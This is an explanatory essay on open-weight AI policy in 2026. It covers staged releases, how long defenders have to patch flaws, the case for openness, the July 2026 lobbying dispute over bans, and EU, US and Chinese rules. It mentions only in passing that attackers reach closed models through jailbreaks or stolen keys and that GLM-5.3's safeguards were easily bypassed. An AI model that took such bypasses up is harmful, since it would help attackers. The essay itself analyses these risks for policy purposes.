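In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step and watches for problems. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

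| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Deceptive text | Hacking | Hacking |
| Who had access first | The public, to smaller versions; research partners, to the full model | Selected organisations that secure important software | Selected security partners |
| Time from announcement to full weights | Nearly nine months | Never released | About two weeks planned |
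| Later public access | Full weights | Fable 5, a related model with safeguards, sold as a service | Full weights |

OpenAI reported in November 2019 that it had seen no strong evidence of GPT-2 being misused. The delay in releasing the full model may have helped people prepare, or the danger may have been small all along. The delay also gave OpenAI less control than it seemed to, because two graduate students had published their own model of the same size in August.

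Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026 to give them a head start, and later sold a related model with safeguards. Unlike a staged release that ends with published weights, this one was never meant to include them, so Anthropic can still tighten access if it finds a problem.

Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 for two weeks before releasing its weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting ones that OpenAI and Anthropic place on their strongest hacking models. Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control what people did with the weights. Two weeks was enough time to run many tests and fix some flaws that partners found, but not for most organisations to install the fixes. The safeguards were also easy to bypass when Anthropic tested them in September. The model's Hugging Face page later showed 410,074 download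 requests in a month.

Staged release is most useful when the developer learns something at each step that could change the next one. If a company has already promised to publish the weights on a certain date, a staged release is closer to advance notice.

### What defenders must do with the lag

Open-weight models trail closed ones by several months, which could give defenders time to prepare. This works only if

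time to find flaws + time to fix them + time to install the fixes < capability lag

Defenders' preparation time starts when they get access to the closed model, so they need that access promptly. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If defenders spend one month finding a flaw and two months fixing it, less than two months remain for everyone to install the fix.

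The lag between closed and open-weight models may give defenders enough time to patch a web browser that updates itself, but not to protect hospitals that leave flaws unfixed for years. Some attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight model, because they get into closed ones with stolen keys or jailbreaks. The lag could also shrink, so defenders cannot safely plan around its average length.

Biology is harder still. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a post on the company's website on 27 July 2026 that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. If so, a lag of a few months would help little. Amodei presented this as a worry that testing should settle, not an established fact.

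### The case for openness

Supporters of open weights care about who has power over AI as well as what models can do. If only a few companies control the best models, they can set prices, decide what millions of people may ask and cut off customers they dislike. EleutherAI warned in 2022 that secrecy leaves models with the organisations best able to do large-scale harm. Kapoor and colleagues also list the distribution of decision-making power among the benefits of open models. Open weights let a university or a small company run a model without asking its developer, although power remains unequal because the largest models need expensive hardware.

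Open weights also allow public scrutiny, though this is limited when the training data is not released. Researchers can publish what they find even if the developer objects, which matters most when the developer has a reason to hide a fault.

National independence became a more pressing argument for releasing weights in June 2026, when the US order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. A government with a copy of a model's weights can keep using the model if relations with the developer's country break down. Just Security points out that most governments, universities and public-interest institutions cannot afford to build a leading model, and expects them to adapt open ones to their own languages and laws.

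It may still depend on that developer for the next version. According to *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026), China promotes its open models to governments in Africa, Asia and the Middle East through training and partnerships. The House committees warn that a cheap model can become "costly to depend on and harder still to replace". They compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. However, a downloaded model is easier to move between suppliers than a telephone network.

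For dissidents, the main advantage of open weights is privacy. A person who runs a model offline needs no account, and no provider keeps a record of their questions. A provider that keeps such records can be ordered to hand them over. Ferrari reports that a US judge ordered OpenAI in January to give news organisations 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, for a copyright case. An authoritarian government could demand conversations that include names.

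Open weights help people avoid surveillance and control, whatever their purpose. But a model may have learned its developer's censorship. Ferrari notes that CAISI found such censorship in DeepSeek's weights in 2025. Offline models also protect secret police from scrutiny. For example, the Chinese influence operation that OpenAI discovered used models on its own machines.

### The dispute of July 2026

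Kimi K3 led to a lobbying fight over these arguments. As the White House accused its developer, Moonshot, of distillation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Companies that use or support open models feared a ban.

Twenty-five organisations published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on the chipmaker Nvidia's website on 24 July 2026. They argued that open weights increase competition, give customers control over their data and let many researchers look for faults. They accepted that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but replied that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers and that closed models create a few "single points of failure". They asked the government to fund shared computing and datasets and to avoid "premature restrictions".

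Google and OpenAI joined the signatories over the following weekend. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes accusations that the company wanted to protect its business from competition.

Amodei replied in his post of 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning their use by American companies would not stop criminals, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American companies. He was more worried that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models, perhaps in secret, and use them for war or repression.

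He instead proposed tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with the letter on competition and customer control but not on safety. He thought wide access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

The two sides were therefore closer on bans than the public argument suggested. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported their agreement in its headline. They differed on whether to assume that openness improves security. The letter's example of open-source software only partly supports openness, because people who want to misuse a model have no reason to adopt a corrected version. Amodei's proposal to test first is more persuasive on this point, if the tests cover what people can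 do after altering the weights.

His claim about bans is less complete, because it covers deliberate misuse but not the risk that an honest company adopts a model with hidden faults. The House committees emphasise this second risk, and a restriction on business use could reduce it.

#### Commercial interests

Nvidia sells more chips as open models spread, regardless of who develops the models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Nvidia has also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models. Reflection signed the letter too. Chip controls like those Amodei wants would reduce Nvidia's sales in China.

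Other signatories had their own reasons for signing. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models. According to Ferrari, Microsoft told Axios in June that it was considering using a version of DeepSeek V4, or another open model, to run one of its Copilot products more cheaply. Meta, Google and OpenAI have both open and closed models, so they could support openness without releasing their most valuable weights.

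Anthropic earns its money from closed models. Controls on chips and distillation would slow some of its cheapest competitors, and open-weight developers could find mandatory tests harder to pass because they cannot rely on filters or user bans after release. Uren cites an Axios report in which an anonymous source close to the administration said that leading AI developers or their allies lobbied for a ban every few months. The source did not name a company, so the claim neither confirms nor disproves Amodei's account.

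Tech Policy Press called a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but said the industry campaign had gone too far, because opposing a ban does not justify exempting open models from duties to reduce risk. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) had similarly argued that governments should not treat the choice as simply open or closed.

### The law in December 2026

#### European Union

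The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them. Developers are exempt from this requirement if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its design and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

The exemption does not cover all open-weight models. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require large users to negotiate separate terms. That would rule out Llama 2's licence and probably the newer licences of some large Chinese models.

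Developers also lose the exemption if their model poses "systemic risk". They must then test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, although the Commission can designate other models. By the estimates given earlier, BLOOM used about one twenty-fifth of this threshold and GPT-4 about twice the threshold. Kimi K2.5 used a little over half of it, yet scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's capabilities index. A computation threshold can therefore miss a capable model that its developer trained efficiently or partly by distillation.

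The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. Such an order can end access to a closed model. It can also stop the developer of an open-weight model from distributing it, but it cannot retrieve copies that others have already downloaded.

#### United States

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions in the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

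The US government has since restricted closed models more directly than open ones. According to the law firm King & Spalding, a January 2025 rule would have required an export licence for closed weights trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the rule for exempting weights that anyone could download. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and its July 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged open-source and open-weight models.

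The order to Anthropic in June 2026 also concerned closed models. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that it required a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called such a worldwide requirement unprecedented and reported that a customer with employees in Canada was challenging it in court. The government has since reversed the order, but the question of whether using a model over the internet legally counts as an export could return.

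The US government has taken less action against Chinese open-weight models than officials threatened. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that a government panel approved adding the companies to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou found that by mid-October the administration had neither banned Chinese models from the commercial market nor added any company to the list over distillation.

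Anthropic had meanwhile tightened its defences against distillation, and said this had cut the amount of reasoning text that distillers could extract by 90 to 99 percent. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, suggested that such measures might reduce the need for government action. Distillation was also a disputed reason for punishing Moonshot. Dean Ball of OpenAI doubted that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance, even though OpenAI could expect to gain if Moonshot were punished.

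Congress has focused on government purchases. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would set a similar rule for the Defense Department and name ten Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Both were still proposals when Zhou described them. In their report of 20 November, the House committees recommend building American alternatives and finding out where Chinese models are in use, which they say is often hard to track.

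#### China

China supports open models and is also tightening its control over them. Its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House committees. Ferrari reports that Alibaba had kept its largest models closed since late 2025 but, within days of President Xi's speech in July, promised to release the weights of its flagship.

China's commerce ministry proposed export controls in October, partly to prevent misuse of systems that can write and alter malicious software by themselves, according to AsiaOne. Exporters had to start registering certain overseas transfers immediately, before the rules were final. On 22 October an account linked to state media said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global*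 (2026). Companies could thus still release models openly, but under closer official supervision.

The Chinese draft exempts hosted models, whereas the American order of June restricted access to hosted models whose weights had never left Anthropic's control.

### What a ban or export control can reach

Governments can restrict companies and services much more easily than files.

| Measure | What it can reach | What it misses |
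|---|---|---|
| Ban on use by American companies | Hosts, employers and software sellers under US law | Criminals and foreign users |
| Ban on government purchases | Agencies and their suppliers | The rest of the market |
| Entity List | American sales to the listed developer | Downloads of its models |
| US export licence for weights | American developers that want to publish | Chinese releases and misuse inside the United States |
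| Chinese export licence | New Chinese releases that contain restricted technology | Online services and weights already public |
| Chip controls | The training of future models | Existing weights |

The Entity List does little to restrict downloads of model weights. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was already on the list when it published the weights of GLM-5.3. App bans have a similar limit. Ferrari describes how Germany's data protection authority asked Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek's app because it sent users' data to China. The request did not affect copies of the model on German companies' own servers.

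An export licence requirement for American weights would apply before developers publish them, the last point at which anyone can stop a release. But Just Security argues that developers would have to check who their users are, which would end open access in practice. The requirement would probably also lead foreign users to switch to Chinese models. It makes more sense for a model well ahead of any open alternative than for one that matches what people can already download.

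Bans are harder to enforce against derivatives, because a company can fine-tune a Chinese model, rename it and sell it inside another product. The draft defence bill would therefore also cover models "substantially derived" from restricted ones through fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. That could include American models. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, has disclosed that some of the training for its open-weight model Inkling drew on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Ferrari. Whether the rule would cover Inkling depends on what "substantially" means, and a buyer cannot tell from the weights how much a model learned from another.

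Testing before release avoids some of these problems, but a national testing rule would not bind developers in other countries. Amodei accepts that tests would need to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons. The two governments have a channel for discussing it. AsiaOne reports that in September they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a way to warn each other of incidents.
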